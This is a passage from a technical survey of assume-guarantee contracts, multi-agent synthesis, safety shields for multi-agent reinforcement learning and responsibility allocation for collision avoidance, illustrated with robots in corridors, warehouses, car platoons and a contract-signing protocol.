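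Even for safety properties, the wording of the obligation matters. The obvious wording is "*E* implies *M*", where *E* is the assumption about the environment and *M* is the guarantee. Abadi and Lamport point out in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) that a system can satisfy this even if it breaks its guarantee first, as long as the environment breaks the assumption later. Suppose the first robot swerves left at step 5, and the second swerves at step 9 to avoid it. The statement "if the second robot always keeps right, so does the first" is then true because the second robot did not always keep right, although the first robot caused the trouble. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of his players gets injured, and who could keep his promise by injuring one himself.

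Abadi and Lamport solve this by requiring *M* to stay true for at least one step longer than *E*. The first robot's swerve at step 5 then breaks its obligation, because the second robot was still keeping right at step 5. The extra step also means that if both robots swerve at step 5, both violate their obligations, even though each kept right for as long as the other did. A robot can meet this stricter requirement only if its makers can ensure its next move based on what has happened so far. If it kept right at each step only because the other robot did so at that same step, the argument would be circular again.

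In *Composing Specifications* (1993), Abadi and Lamport treat the general case, in which a system of many parts should guarantee *M* under an outside assumption *E*, and each part guarantees its own property under its own assumption. Whoever combines the parts must show that their guarantees together imply *M*, and that each part's assumption follows from *E* and the guarantees of the parts around it. In the corridor, *E* could be that nobody else comes in.

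Liveness properties need more care, but some methods handle them. Abadi and Lamport's 1994 method covers both safety and liveness, and Tsay gives composition rules that allow liveness properties in the assumptions. At the doorway, a simple priority rule is enough. If the first robot goes without waiting and the second follows, the first robot's guarantee no longer depends on the second, so the chain rule applies.

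### Replacing and combining parts

Benveniste and colleagues set out a general theory of such agreements in *Contracts for System Design* (2018). They define a contract as a pair (*A*, *G*) of sets of executions. *A* contains the executions in which the environment behaves as the component assumes, and *G* contains those in which the component does what it should. A component fulfils the contract if every execution it can produce in *A* is also in *G*, so the contract places no requirement on the component when the assumption fails.

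A new contract (*A*′, *G*′) refines an old one (*A*, *G*) if two conditions hold:

- *A* ⊆ *A*′, so the new contract accepts every environment behaviour that the old one accepted, and perhaps more.
- *G*′ ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*, so wherever the old assumption holds, the new guarantee is at least as strong as the old one.

Any component that fulfils the new contract then also fulfils the old one. If an execution of the component lies in *A*, it also lies in *A*′. The new contract therefore requires it to lie in *G*′, and by the second condition it lies in *G*. A replacement part may therefore assume less and guarantee more, and nobody has to repeat the proofs for the other parts.

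In the warehouse, the formula of Mitsch and colleagues required the robot to have 1.91 metres of clearance before accelerating if obstacles could move at 1 m/s. A new model that allows for obstacles at 2 m/s needs 3.11 metres. It can replace the old model because it assumes less and guarantees the same. A model that assumed obstacles never exceed 0.5 m/s could not replace it, even if its guarantee were much better, because the trolley may move at 1 m/s. Refinement protects only what the old contract covers, so if that contract did not require the robot to reach its destination, the more cautious robot is a valid replacement even though it may never get past the trolley in a narrow aisle.

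To combine two contracts, a designer works out what the pair still needs from outside. The guarantee of the pair is that both guarantees hold. Its assumption is the weakest *A* for which

*A* ∩ *G*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ and *A* ∩ *G*₁ ⊆ *A*₂

where each *G* also includes the executions in which that component's own assumption fails. In words, the outside assumption and the second component's guarantee must together give what the first component assumes, and vice versa. For the trolley and the robot, this comes down to the limit on slopes.

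The calculation also lets the designer see the mistake at the doorway. The first robot assumes that the second eventually goes, and the second assumes that the first does. The weakest *A* that satisfies both conditions is that at least one of them eventually goes. The robots do not discharge this assumption for each other, and nobody outside can discharge it for them.

*Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2021) describes an algorithm that automatically produces the contract along with the agents. In the paper's example, two factory robots share a crossing. They must not enter it at the same moment, and each must eventually cross after it arrives. Neither can ensure this alone, because whenever one enters, the other might too. The algorithm therefore gives each robot a certificate, a statement about its behaviour that the other may rely on. For example, the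 second robot's certificate could be that if both are at the crossing, it does not go next. The first robot can then enter regardless of the second. If the first robot's certificate is that it never blocks the crossing, the second gets across as well.

Each robot *i* has to satisfy

*ψ*ᵢ ∧ (*Ψ*ᵢ → *φ*ᵢ)

where *ψ*ᵢ is its own certificate, *Ψ*ᵢ is the combination of everyone else's certificates, and *φ*ᵢ is the part of the overall requirement that concerns it. A robot must keep its own certificate whatever the others do, so the reasoning is not circular. It only has to satisfy the rest if the others keep theirs. Finkbeiner and Passing prove that suitable certificates exist whenever the robots can meet the overall requirement at all, because a complete description of a robot's behaviour can serve as its certificate.

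The algorithm looks for short certificates first, because a long one would not simplify anything. In tests, it was much faster than other tools when short certificates existed and added little work when they did not. If one robot later gets a different job, engineers can redesign only that robot, as long as it behaves as before at crossings. Adalat and colleagues use certified contracts in a similar way for learned policies.

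### Building agents for partners with goals of their own

In synthesis, a computer constructs an agent from a description of its goal, instead of checking an existing agent. When it constructs several agents at once, the designer has to decide how badly each agent's partners may behave. Chatterjee and Henzinger's *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (2007) compared three answers. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be two processes with some choices still open, *P*₁′ and *P*₂′ the finished versions, and *Φ*₁ and *Φ*₂ their goals.

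- **Cooperative synthesis** requires that *P*₁′ ∥ *P*₂′ satisfy both goals. Each process only has to work with the exact partner that the computer built for it.
- **Adversarial synthesis** requires that *P*₁′ ∥ *P*₂ satisfy *Φ*₁ and that *P*₁ ∥ *P*₂′ satisfy *Φ*₂. Each process has to succeed whatever the other does with its open choices.
- **Assume-guarantee synthesis** requires that *P*₁′ ∥ *P*₂ satisfy *Φ*₂ → *Φ*₁, that *P*₁ ∥ *P*₂′ satisfy *Φ*₁ → *Φ*₂, and that *P*₁′ ∥ *P*₂′ satisfy both goals. Each process has to succeed with any partner that meets its own goal.

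The last condition addresses the doorway problem. Two robots that wait for each other satisfy both implications, since neither meets its goal, but they fail the joint test.

Chatterjee and Henzinger tried all three on mutual exclusion, a standard problem in which two processes share something that only one may use at a time, such as a corridor just wide enough for one robot. Each process aims never to be inside at the same time as the other, and to get in eventually whenever it asks. A process asks by raising a flag and then setting a shared marker to the other's turn. The computer has to choose each process's waiting condition from eight candidates.

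Cooperative synthesis accepts a pair in which each process waits until the other hands back the turn. A process hands back the turn only when it asks to enter, so if it asks once and never again, its partner may wait forever. Adversarial synthesis finds no solution, because an unrestricted partner can enter while the first process is inside, even though this violates the partner's own goal. Under assume-guarantee synthesis, only one of the eight conditions works. A process waits only while the other's flag is up and the marker shows that it is the other's turn. This is Peterson's protocol, a well-known solution that a person had devised.

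*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool for this kind of synthesis. In their experiments, the cooperative version showed its weakness by producing a pair of processes in which the second waited forever if the first got stuck in its own work elsewhere. With an assume-guarantee solution, they could extend one process without changing the other. Building the pair and then extending one process took 74 seconds, compared with 263 seconds to build the extended pair all at once.

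The method becomes much harder when each process has information that the other cannot see, as is usual for real agents. Bloem and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then solve the problem in every case, even for basic safety properties. Their tool therefore limits how much memory each process may have, and raises the limit if it finds no solution.

An assume-guarantee solution may not exist even when two agents could work together well. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* gives an example with two processes that send signals. The first must keep signalling forever, but never twice in a row. The second must signal exactly one tick after each of the first's signals, and must never be silent for two ticks in a row. Both succeed if the first signals every second tick. But the first could also meet its own goal by signalling every third tick, and then the second could not meet its goal.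 To get a solution, the designer would have to add signalling every second tick to the first process's goal, because the method does not identify what agents need from each other unless it is written into their goals.

### Signing a contract with a stranger

Chatterjee and Raman (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing*, applied the three approaches to the problem of two people signing a contract over the internet, where whoever signs first may never get a signature back. In the protocols they studied, the originator first tells the recipient that she intends to sign, and he replies that he does too. She then sends her signature, and he sends his. If something goes wrong, either can ask a trusted third party to resolve the exchange by issuing replacement signatures. In the existing protocols, only the originator can ask the third party to abort the exchange. Messages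 between the two people may get lost, but messages to and from the third party always arrive eventually.

Each person should end up with either the other's signature or an abort token, which certifies that the exchange is off. Someone who gets an abort token should also be assured that the other person does not have their signature. The third party's goal is to answer requests, treat both people alike, and never issue both signatures and abort tokens for the same exchange.

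Adversarial synthesis fails because it requires the recipient to be safe even if the originator and the third party work together against him. The third party could send both people their replacement signatures and then send the recipient an abort token, leaving him with two contradictory documents. This also violates the third party's own goal. Or the originator could announce that she intends to sign and then do nothing. If the recipient also waits, neither gets anything. Chatterjee and Raman go through every move the recipient could make, and each time the others can make him fail only by violating the originator's goal or the third party's.

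Cooperative synthesis produces protocols, but people can cheat in them. In one of them, the third party deals with each person separately, on the assumption that both will ask for a replacement signature. The recipient can exploit this by going to the third party as soon as he gets the first message. He then receives the originator's signature without having replied to her, and she cannot get his because the third party needs his reply before it can help her. A certified mail protocol published by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner had this flaw.

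Assume-guarantee synthesis rules out such protocols. The third party must send the same outcome to both people, whatever the first request is, and must never contradict that outcome later. Chatterjee and Raman define an attack as a way for some participants to meet all their own goals while another participant's goal fails, and they prove that no assume-guarantee solution allows one. Of the existing protocols they examined, the one by Kremer and Markowitch is an assume-guarantee solution. The one by Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie is fair to both signers but does not meet the third party's goal as Chatterjee and Raman define it. Their analysis also led to a new protocol, in which both the originator and the recipient can abort.

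They also show why the two people need a third party. Without one, once both have said they intend to sign, the originator can either wait or send her signature. If she waits forever, neither gets a signature, so both implications hold but the joint test fails, as at the doorway. If she signs, the recipient can keep her signature and stop, which meets his goal but not hers. A third party that follows the rules above meets its own goal whatever the two people do. This gives each of them a guarantee that does not depend on the other, much as the priority rule does at the doorway.

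### Partners who would rather do harm

Assume-guarantee synthesis treats a partner as selfish first and hostile second. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski (2004), in *Games with Secure Equilibria*, studied players who first try to get as much as they can for themselves and then try to leave their opponent with as little as possible. If each player has a single goal, such a player ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as follows:

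1. Only its own goal succeeds.
2. Both goals succeed.
3. Both fail.
4. Only the opponent's goal succeeds.

A secure equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can move to an outcome it ranks higher. If both players' goals succeed in such an equilibrium, a player who changes strategy to harm the other lets the other make the first player's goal fail too. Chatterjee and Henzinger prove that assume-guarantee synthesis has a solution exactly when there is a secure equilibrium in which both goals succeed.

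This assumption is weaker than the one behind rational synthesis, a related method that Bloem and colleagues describe in their survey of assumptions. Rational synthesis proposes a strategy to every agent and relies on each to follow it because none would do better by switching. But an agent might switch to another strategy that serves it just as well, and the guarantee would then no longer apply. An assume-guarantee solution holds whichever strategy the partner uses to meet its goal.

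*Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023) illustrates how much designers gain by assuming that a partner will protect its own interests. Two policies with different destinations control the same robot. At each step they bid for the right to choose the next move, and the winner pays its bid to the loser. In one example, each policy needs more than half of the total budget to be sure of reaching its destination against an arbitrary opponent, so they can't both be sure of success. If each can assume that the other will not ruin its own chances, each needs only a little more than a quarter of the budget, and both can be sure of success.

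The guarantee gives no protection against a partner that is willing to give up its own goal. The implication *Φ*₂ → *Φ*₁ is true whenever *Φ*₂ is false, so the second agent can do any harm to the first as long as it fails at its own goal too. By Chatterjee and Raman's definition, the third party who sends the recipient contradictory documents is not attacking, since it does not meet its own goal. The recipient can show both documents to prove that the third party misbehaved, but he still has no clear contract. A partner can also cause such harm without malice. A robot with a faulty sensor or a hacked controller may fail at its own task and harm others in the process, and so may a person whose real aims differ from those the designer wrote down.

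The problem is worse for collisions. Suppose both robots in the corridor have "no head-on collision" among their goals. The first robot has to meet its goals only if the second meets its own, which the second fails to do if they collide. The first robot's implication therefore holds in every execution that ends in a collision. If the second robot came towards it on the wrong side, the first could drive straight on and still satisfy the implication. Only the joint test requires the first robot to avoid collisions, and this test covers only the partner that the computer built for it.

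A designer can strengthen the requirement by limiting the second robot's goal to its own conduct, such as keeping right, while keeping collision avoidance in the first robot's goal. The first robot must then avoid colliding with any partner that keeps right. It still has no duty towards a partner that doesn't keep right, whereas RSS requires a driver with priority to try not to hit someone who fails to yield.

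## Agents that learn inside a certified contract

A proof about a synthesized program stays valid until somebody changes the program, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy. Designers can still guarantee safety by proving that every action available to the agent is safe, whichever ones it learns to prefer. A shield restricts the agent to such actions, both during and after training. When several agents share a space, designers have to certify their shields together, because one agent's action may be safe only if the others act in a certain way at the same moment.

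### How a shield is computed

A designer needs a safety specification, which defines the unsafe states, and a model of the environment, which lists every state that could follow each state and action. The model doesn't need exact probabilities. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, record only whether a transition is possible. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states:

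1. Delete every unsafe state.
2. Delete every state in which each available action could lead to a deleted state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to delete.

In each remaining state, the shield allows exactly those actions that cannot lead to a deleted state.

For example, suppose a robot rolls towards a wall. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it, or raise it by one, up to a maximum of three, and it then moves that many squares. At speed 2 with no free squares, it must move at least one square and so hits the wall, so the algorithm deletes this state. It then deletes the state with speed 3 and two free squares, because slowing to 2 leads to the state just deleted and any other action causes an immediate crash. At speed 3 with three free squares, the robot can still stop in time by slowing down at every step, so the algorithm keeps this state, and the shield only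 allows the robot to slow down there.

The model can leave out anything that couldn't lead to an accident. To prevent collisions between agents, *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) models only the agents' relative positions and leaves out walls and rewards.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to use a shield. In pre-shielding, the agent can choose only from the safe actions. In post-shielding, it proposes any action and the shield replaces unsafe ones. Melcer and colleagues use post-shielding and train the agent on the action it took and on a penalty for the one it proposed.

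The same algorithm can compute a central shield for a group of agents by treating them as a single player that chooses joint actions. But the number of combined states quickly becomes too large as agents are added. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reports that central shields could not be computed for more than two agents on its grid maps. A central shield also needs instant communication, because it must receive every agent's proposed action before any agent moves.

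### Two agents and one unsafe combination

Adalat and colleagues use an example with two agents to explain what agents lose without a central shield. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. For instance, the agents could be robots at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one, where 1 means going in and 0 means waiting. Suppose the team earns the most reward if the first robot goes in and the second waits, the joint action (1, 0).

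A central shield allows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the team can learn the best choice. Without one, each robot has its own mask, the set of actions it may currently choose from. The robots choose independently, so any action in one mask can occur with any action in the other. If the designer assumes nothing about how the other robot behaves, a robot's mask can include only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does. Going in is never safe in this sense, because the other robot might go in too. Both masks therefore contain only 0, and the robots wait at (0, 0).

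Now suppose the second robot takes on the obligation to always play 0. The first robot can rely on this, so its mask can contain both 0 and 1. The possible joint actions are then (0, 0) and (1, 0), which include the best one and exclude the crash. The team has given up (0, 1), but no pair of masks could keep all three safe combinations. To allow both (1, 0) and (0, 1), each mask would have to contain 1, which would also allow the crash, (1, 1).

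### Independent permissions and ordered promises

Melcer and colleagues compute a central shield first and then split it into masks. For each situation, their algorithm picks one safe joint action and then tries to add more actions to each agent's mask. It adds an action only if every joint action this would allow is safe. In the example, it might start with (0, 0) and add 1 to the first robot's mask, because (1, 0) is safe. It then cannot add 1 to the second robot's mask, because this would allow (1, 1). Melcer and colleagues say that such an algorithm gives one agent the "right of way".

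This is better than trusting nobody, but the result depends on an arbitrary starting action and the arbitrary order in which the algorithm processes the robots. If it processes the second robot first, that robot gets the right of way and the team can never play (1, 0). The algorithm does not take rewards into account.

The algorithm also checks that each agent can work out the shield's next state from its own observations. Suppose several agents each control a valve and can see the flow of water through every valve, but not whether the other valves are open. Water flows through an open valve only some of the time, so an agent that sees no flow through another agent's valve can't tell whether it is closed. If the shield's next state depended on whether that valve was open, the agents could lose track of which masks apply.

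Melcer and colleagues prove that their masks enforce everything the central shield enforces and always allow at least one safe joint action. In their experiments, agents with separate masks did about as well as agents with a central shield. A poster by Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in gridworlds during training or evaluation, compared with thousands during training without a shield. The method still requires computing the central shield, which is often the hardest part.

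Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate shield for each agent, using a small model that includes only what that agent observes. Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives at random. Each of the other nine observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and every second chooses to brake at 2 m/s², keep its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². All gaps must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, both stop and can no longer be controlled.

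If each shield only has to maintain the gap to the car ahead, a shield exists only for the rearmost car, because any other car could be hit from behind and then be unable to control its distance from the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore compute the shields in order from the back. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that it never hits the car ahead. The next car's shield can assume this, so it only has to deal with the traffic in front, and so on up the line. Each agent relies only on agents earlier in the order, as in the chain rule, so the reasoning is never circular. The limit on how hard the front car may brake is a rule in RSS, but here it is part of the model.

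Computing a separate shield for each car was much faster than computing one central shield. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they lowered the largest allowed gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full range of gaps, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine cars.

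The order also helps with the moving target problem. Under the shields, no car is affected by the cars behind it, so the cars can learn one at a time from the front, each behind a car whose policy no longer changes. Brorholt and colleagues scored the cars by adding up the gaps between them, so lower was better. The shielded cars scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for a random baseline. The best policy trained without a shield scored 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing, even though its training had penalised unsafe states.

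Someone has to find suitable guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. An ordered chain also has to start with an agent that can keep its guarantee without relying on another agent's. If two agents can each keep their guarantee only because the other does, neither can come first in the chain.

### Certifying all the obligations at once

Adalat and colleagues remove the need for an order by certifying every agent's obligation in a single computation:

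1. **Obligations.** The designer writes the shared safety requirement in a temporal logic that can express conditions such as "always" and "at the next step". A candidate contract assigns each agent one formula in the same logic, and together these formulas must imply the shared requirement.
2. **Monitors.** A program turns each obligation into a small state machine that follows what happens. It enters a bad state as soon as the obligation has been broken beyond repair.
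3. **Product.** The program combines the model of the environment with all the monitors. Each state of this product records both the situation and the status of every obligation.
4. **Winning region.** The program starts with all the product states and deletes those in which any monitor is in a bad state. It also deletes a state if it can't find a non-empty mask for every agent such that all combinations of allowed actions lead only to states it has not deleted. It repeats this until nothing changes, and what remains is called the greatest fixed point.
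5. **Masks.** If the initial state is in the winning region, the contract is certified. For each state in the region, the program chooses masks that satisfy the condition in step 4, preferring larger ones, and gives each agent its own.

The safety proof again uses induction. The agents start in the winning region, and any combination of actions from their masks keeps them there. No monitor therefore enters a bad state, so every obligation holds, and together the obligations imply the shared requirement. The agents rely on each other in a circle, but one computation produces all the masks that enforce the obligations, so every obligation an agent relies on is enforced.

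Obligations can also depend on what has already happened. In the corridor, the second robot could promise to wait until the first has left, instead of waiting forever. The logic can express this promise, but not a promise that the first robot will eventually leave, because that is a liveness property.

Adalat and colleagues use a task called Pressure Plate to show what such promises make possible. Two agents, the holders, keep doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until someone reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back through any door it has entered. If the runner's mask doesn't rely on any promises from the holders, the runner can't enter any door, because a holder might step off its plate. Under the certified contract, each holder promises not to leave its plate until someone reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

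Agents may still earn little reward under a certified contract. The program therefore checks many candidates before training and puts the certified ones in a library. During training, a selection rule tries each contract for a block of episodes. It comes to favour those with the highest recent team reward, and in most tasks it also gives a bonus to those it has tried less often. A stricter contract can make good teamwork easier to learn, so the rule does not simply choose the contract that allows the most actions.

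### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested 15 learning methods in six environments. The methods included independent learning, penalties for unsafe behaviour, ordinary shields and the new contracts. The table lists what each environment forbids, whether ordinary independent masks can enforce the ban, and how many candidate contracts the search checked and how many it certified.

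| Environment | What must never happen | Learning agents | Independent masks possible? | Contracts checked | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | The gap between two cars closes or gets too large | 2 | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | An agent's reserved route is blocked | 2 | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | A train gets stuck in a deadlock | 2 | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | An attempt to load food fails | 2 | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
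| Pressure Plate | The runner is cut off from its way back | 3 | No | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE, a warehouse | An unloaded robot blocks one carrying a requested shelf | 2 | No | 1,369 | 16 |

Independent masks fail in Connector because an agent has no action that would force a teammate to stay off the agent's reserved route, so the teammate has to promise to do so. In the warehouse, a robot blocking the way and the robot behind it sometimes have to make compatible moves at the same step, and neither has a move that is safe whatever the other does.

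Where ordinary shields were possible, agents using the contracts earned higher rewards, close to those of a shielded program that chooses everyone's actions centrally. The evidence about rewards is modest, because Adalat and colleagues ran each setting three times and the default tasks had only two or three learning agents. The safety claim rests on the proof rather than these experiments. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, excluding the time to build the library of contracts.

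The search found few useful extra promises. No environment had more than two certified contracts that were stricter than the shared requirement, and the warehouse had none. The benefit in the warehouse must therefore have come from jointly certifying the robots' ordinary duties to make way for each other, not from extra promises. In Pressure Plate, the program checked only two candidates, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could find the holders' promises among many candidates.

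### What the theorems require

Computing a shield requires a finite model of the environment that includes every outcome relevant to safety. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis present a way to learn shields when neither a model nor a safety specification is available. A proof based on a known model does not automatically apply to a shield learned without one.

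In *VACS*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) apply assume-guarantee shields to groups of language models that reason about a problem together. A verifier checks each proposed reasoning step against formal rules. If a step fails, the shield substitutes one that passes, or abstains if it can't find one. Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantee to steps that the verifier approves, and do not claim that the proposed steps include a correct one.

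Every agent must also choose from its mask at every step. The first robot may enter the corridor only because the second robot's mask rules out entering, so the proof would be invalid if the second robot were unmasked. This condition is reasonable in a warehouse where one company controls all the robots. On a public road, human drivers have no masks, and other manufacturers might not install compatible ones.

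Each agent must be able to work out its current mask from the active contract and its own observations. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. Each agent's shield tracks every situation consistent with what the agent has seen and allows only actions permitted in all of them. Even two robots that see nothing can reach their targets without colliding if their shields count the steps in a suitable, agreed sequence of moves.

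Yang and Yoshida also tested agents that moved at random on small grids. None of the shielded agents collided, but some shields ran out of actions guaranteed to be safe. With three agents on a 4 by 4 grid, this happened in 41.4% of runs when the agents could see one square away and in 2.2% when they could see two. A more cautious shield never failed in this way, but it often made agents stay still, and all three reached their targets in less than 1% of runs. Without a shield, 96.9% of runs ended in a collision.

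The agents may change contracts only between episodes, and all of them must change together. Suppose contract A requires the second robot to wait at the corridor, and contract B requires the first to wait. Either contract is safe if both robots follow it. But if the first robot follows A while the second follows B, both may enter and crash. The agents therefore have to agree on a contract before each episode, although they don't need to communicate during it.

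Adalat and colleagues also prove that if a contract in a library allows an optimal policy, the team can achieve the best possible safe reward under that contract. They do not prove that the search will find such a contract or that the agents will learn the policy. If the search or the learning fails, the team may earn less reward, but it stays safe.

### Contracts with a required probability of success

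These contracts prevent bad events but do not require agents to finish anything. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) sets requirements for completing tasks. In its running example, a rook, a king and a knight move through a maze as they would in chess, pressing plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. A contract for one event, such as pressing the blue plate, sets a time limit and a minimum probability that the agent succeeds within it. The agent must achieve this probability from every state where it might have to start.

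Because the minimum applies from every possible starting state, a designer can multiply the probabilities for successive events. If a task consists of five successive events that each succeed with probability at least 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. The contract does not specify which agent does the work, so a team can replace one agent with another that meets the same terms, as long as the new assignment is possible (the knight, for example, can't hold down two plates at once).

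Klukas and Neary's algorithm repeatedly assigns events to agents, trains the agents and measures how often they succeed. In the maze, the king reached one of the plates in about 1% of attempts and the throne in 55%. The algorithm then switched to a different route and later assigned two of that route's plates to the knight.

The method allows only one event to be in progress at a time. It assumes that agents not involved in that event can idle without interfering with the active agents or changing the environment. This works in the maze because pieces can share a square. In a narrow corridor, an idle robot could block the way. The assumption excludes most of the conflicts that shields have to deal with. Klukas and Neary leave relaxing this assumption and allowing simultaneous events to future work.

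Klukas and Neary tested the method on three other tasks with five training runs each, and observed 100% success in the final evaluations. In separate timing tests on a single processor, the comparison methods' training loops took about 7 to 11 times as long as theirs. Those tests used only three runs per task and did not measure how long each method needed to reach a given success rate. Klukas and Neary's agents also used a simpler learning algorithm, so the tests do not show how much of the time saved was due to the contracts.

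A perfect score in a limited number of tests does not prove that a team always succeeds. Klukas and Neary ran 50 additional final tests for each trained team. A team with a 2% chance of failing each test would have about a 36% chance of passing all 50, if the tests were independent.

More tests of the same kind would narrow this uncertainty, but they might not establish that an agent fulfils its contract. Suppose an agent can start from any of 100 squares, and it always fails from one and always succeeds from the rest. If each square is equally likely in testing, the agent's measured success rate will be about 99%. Its guaranteed success rate is zero, because the contract has to hold from the worst starting square too. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that their estimates are not certified worst-case probabilities, and that certification would require bounds that hold for every starting state.

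## Dividing the duty to avoid a collision

Under RSS, a car either makes its proper response or fails to. Other designers treat collision avoidance as an amount of work that agents can divide. Suppose two robots approach each other and will pass safely only if they move 40 centimetres further apart. If each expects the other to carry straight on, each moves the full 40 centimetres, and together they move twice as far as necessary. If each expects the other to get out of the way, neither moves and they collide.

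The simplest solution is for each robot to make half of the change in velocity needed to avoid a collision. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha proposed this in 2008 as reciprocal velocity obstacles, where a velocity obstacle is the set of velocities at which a robot would hit another. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, describe optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) as a popular strategy that also started from equal shares. In 2021, Guo and colleagues published a successor that computes unequal shares so that the robots can stay close to their preferred velocities. In all these methods, a robot that makes only its share of the change relies on the other to make the rest.

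### Measuring and splitting the work

To divide the work, designers need to know how much of it a situation requires. Many use a control barrier function, which is a function *h* of the state that is negative exactly when the state is unsafe. For two robots in a corridor, *h* could be the gap between them minus the smallest permissible gap. The robots must together satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

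where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which this safety margin changes, and *α* is a function that is zero at zero and increases with *h*. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. If the robots start in a safe state and always satisfy the inequality, they stay safe. A function qualifies as a control barrier function only if the robots have some way to satisfy the inequality in every safe state.

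For example, suppose the margin is 2 metres and *α*(*h*) is half of *h* per second. The margin may then shrink by up to 1 metre per second, so the two robots' speeds towards each other must add up to at most 1 m/s. A program that controls both robots can check this directly, but if each robot has its own program, neither program has access to the other robot's next move. If the first robot has to allow for the worst case and the other can approach at 1.5 m/s, the first has to back away at 0.5 m/s.

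Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, give each agent a limit of its own instead. They split the rate of change of *h* into the drift *f*, which is the change that would happen if no agent applied any control, and a contribution *p*ᵢ from each of the *N* agents. The joint inequality then becomes

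*f* + *p*₁ + … + *p*_N + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0

and they replace it with one inequality for each agent:

*p*ᵢ + (*f* + *α*(*h*))/*N* − *γ*ᵢ ≥ 0

The number *γ*ᵢ shifts the agent's limit. At zero, the agent has an equal share of the work. A positive shift means that it must do more, and a negative one that it may do less. The shifts can depend on the situation, but in every state they must satisfy

*γ*₁ + … + *γ*_N ≥ 0

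This condition makes the whole group safe. If every agent satisfies its own inequality, adding the inequalities gives *f* + *p*₁ + … + *p*_N + *α*(*h*) ≥ *γ*₁ + … + *γ*_N. The right-hand side is at least zero, so the joint inequality holds. The proof also requires that each agent can always satisfy its own inequality, so a designer can't assign a car a share that requires more braking than the car can do.

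In the corridor, equal shares limit each robot to 0.5 m/s. With shifts of 0.2 and −0.2, the first robot may approach at 0.3 m/s and the second at 0.7 m/s, which again adds up to 1 m/s. Neither robot needs data on the other's speed, as long as the other keeps to its limit.

Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, had already given pairs of agents different responsibility weights, based on how much each agent cares about others compared with itself. Cosner and colleagues point out that this earlier model multiplies by the weights and only works for systems without drift, such as robots that stop as soon as they apply no control. Cars have drift because they keep rolling. If two cars are already approaching too fast, *f* + *α*(*h*) is negative, so a larger weight would give an agent more work instead of more freedom.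 Adding a shift has the same meaning whether *f* + *α*(*h*) is positive or negative.

### Weighting how far each agent deviates

Remy and colleagues' 2024 method keeps the joint inequality as a single constraint. It starts from the control that each agent would choose if it were alone, then looks for the set of controls that satisfies the inequality with the smallest weighted sum of squared deviations from those choices. Each agent has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. An agent with a small weight deviates more, so a smaller weight means more responsibility.

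Suppose two agents need a joint correction of 4 units, a unit of correction from either agent counts equally, and their weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The method minimises 0.25*x*₁² + 0.75*x*₂² subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4. Ignoring small extra terms that keep the calculation stable, the solution is *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1.

The two methods can treat the same situation differently. If the robots in the corridor have desired speeds of 0.1 m/s and 0.9 m/s, their combined speed is just within the limit of 1 m/s, so the joint optimisation leaves both speeds unchanged. With an equal split, Cosner and colleagues' method slows the second robot to 0.5 m/s, although the first leaves most of its allowance unused. This happens because the method lets each robot act without knowing the other's desired speed.

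The methods also serve different purposes. Remy and colleagues allow violations of the joint inequality, at a penalty, so that the calculation always has a solution. This removes the safety guarantee, which they accept because they want to describe how people share the work of avoiding a collision, not to control a car.

### When the shares do not add up

Suppose again that two agents need a joint correction of 4 units. If they split it equally, each contributes 2 and they are safe. But if each expects the other to make three quarters of the correction, each contributes only 1, and the total is half of what they need.

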